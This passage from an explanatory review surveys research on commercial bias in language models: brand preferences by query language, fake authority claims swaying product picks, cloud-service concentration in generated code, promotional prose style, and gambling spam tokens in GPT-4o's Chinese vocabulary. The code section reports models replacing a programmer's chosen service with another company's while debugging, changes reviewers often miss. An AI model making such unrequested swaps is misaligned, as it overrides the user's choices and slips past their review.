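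*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that a search-based assistant mostly named global suppliers when asked in English but named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. A preference for global brands measured in English may therefore be a poor guide to what a model recommends in other languages.

A model may not search the web even when it can. In a small check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had access to web search but answered all 42 brand questions without using it.

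In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how models handle product descriptions like those a search might supply. They listed one real skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical ratings, prices and ingredients. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This is a sensible way to break a tie, since a known brand has a history outside the list. The preference was also weak. In direct comparisons, the models chose an invented brand half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher.

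Marketing language could replace that advantage if it looked like evidence. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical but added an authority claim, such as a made-up clinical trial, to the invented brand's description, the brand won 73% of the time. Warnings that stock was running out, a more obvious sales tactic, raised its success rate only to 12%.

Companies can also pay to advertise in an assistant's interface. Chu and Hou report that OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, and that OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence the answers. Such advertisements are unlikely to have affected the results from Malthouse's team, because the team used the models through APIs rather than the consumer app.

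*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, although harmful sponsored products remained a concern. Work on generated code suggests that preferences learned in training may be harder to remove with a prompt.

### Cloud services in generated code

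When a programmer asks for code that recognises speech, the model usually has to choose a company's service. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied these choices with 17,014 prompts in 30 areas of programming. They tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. More than 78% of the speech-recognition programs used Google's service. In 15 areas where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer services, most models favoured Amazon, followed by Google.

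The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets equal use and rises towards 1 as use becomes concentrated. The median was 0.80, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many providers there were. With five, it means one provider gets all the use, but with 20, four providers could share it equally.

Market share explains only some of the pattern. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in just over 30% of the cloud-hosting programs, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market and appeared in 2%. This mismatch could have causes other than unfairness to Microsoft. The researchers asked mostly for Python and point out that Microsoft's customers may prefer other languages, such as C#. Their prompts for new programs also asked for "open-source services", which could have steered models away from some commercial ones. A model could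 be closely reproducing the mix of services in public Python examples.

Models also sometimes replaced a service the programmer had already chosen, in 2% of about 571,000 responses. For example, when asked to debug a program that used the Dragonfly speech service, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote it to use Google's. Some replacements have an innocent explanation, since a program translated from Python to Java needs tools that work in Java. Only 14.9% of the replacements were Google services. But these changes are easy to miss. When 50 people with programming or research experience judged samples of the altered code, they voted it acceptable 87% of the time.

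Asking a model to be fair and objective didn't significantly reduce the concentration. A model's stated ranking of providers was also a poor guide to the services it used in code, because the two had a significant positive correlation in only 8.1% of cases.

The researchers had no access to the training data and didn't compare base models with assistants, so they couldn't tell whether the preferences came from frequent code examples, post-training or a developer's choice to include more examples of its own services.

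### Polished and upbeat prose

Language models can sound promotional even when they aren't selling anything. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by a language model were more positive in tone than those written by people, by 1.22 standard deviations in one study and 1.03 in another. If tone is normally distributed, a random model appeal would be more positive than a random human one about 81% of the time in the first study and 77% in the second. The model also used more moral language. However, both the people and the model were trying to persuade, so the comparison mainly shows how well, or how heavily, the model imitates an appeal.

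Ordinary essays provide a better test. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models' edits added emotional language and removed the first-person voice. Essays written with a model's help also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than essays people wrote alone. For a learner trying to infer human values from text, the loss of personal experience may matter more than the added emotional language.

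Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training causes much of the style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the study *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which measured 66 features of grammar and style. Assistant models used present participial clauses, such as "delivering comfort on long flights", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Llama's base models came closer to human writing than its assistant versions did.

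*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) had models continue human texts and compared the results with what people had written. The researchers scaled each difference by the normal variation between consecutive passages of human text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models were generally closer to human style than assistants were. If the sales text in a corpus were the main reason for the assistants' polished style, the base models should have shown it too.

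Post-training could produce this style if the people or models judging answers prefer polished writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) suggests that both human feedback and exposure to polished text contribute. But these comparisons cover general features of style, such as participial clauses, which aren't specific to advertising. A more direct test would be to have a base model and its assistant version continue the same plain product descriptions, then count the words of praise each one adds.

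### Gambling spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A released model's vocabulary, the set of tokens its tokenizer can split text into, can contain direct traces of commercial text. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the most common neighbouring pair in a sample, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it appears very often in the sample. Common tokens tend to form earlier and get lower numbers.

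In 2024, the journalist Zeyi Yang reported that GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary contained phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites (recounted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, 2024). In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens longer than two characters. The experts classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 related to pornography. The researchers found none in GPT-4's vocabulary.

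Many ordinary Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a count of longer tokens favours fixed, repeated phrases, such as those in spam. The result therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the Chinese text was spam. One news page in an open corpus repeated a gambling phrase 67 times above and below a normal article.

The team used open corpora to work out how a token's number relates to its frequency, then used that relationship to estimate the share of polluted text. They estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4, a public corpus that they could check, was polluted, compared with a measured 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. When they added such pages to an open corpus at that rate and built a new tokenizer, her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary,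 185,946.

The 0.5% figure depends on how often those pages repeat her name. The researchers estimated that her name alone makes up 0.000085% of the text, then used pages from Common Crawl to scale this up to 0.5%. If the pages in OpenAI's data repeated her name twice as often as the Common Crawl pages, the estimate would halve.

They also report that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Most of this difference seems to come from length. The two tokens have similar ID numbers, which implies similar frequencies, but the formula multiplies frequency by length. Her name has five characters and the greeting has two, so length alone accounts for a factor of 2.5.

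The same method would miss much English spam. Tokenizers commonly split text at spaces before merging frequent pairs, so "best headphones" can't become one token however often it appears. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become one token. The absence of slogans from an English vocabulary isn't evidence that the English text was clean.

The vocabulary also can't show what a model values. A gambling phrase in it means only that the phrase was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, not that GPT-4o favours gambling. GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the model saw the spam in pretraining but not in later stages. Another possibility is that OpenAI built the tokenizer first and then removed much of the spam before pretraining, in which case the model would have read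 less spam than the vocabulary suggests.
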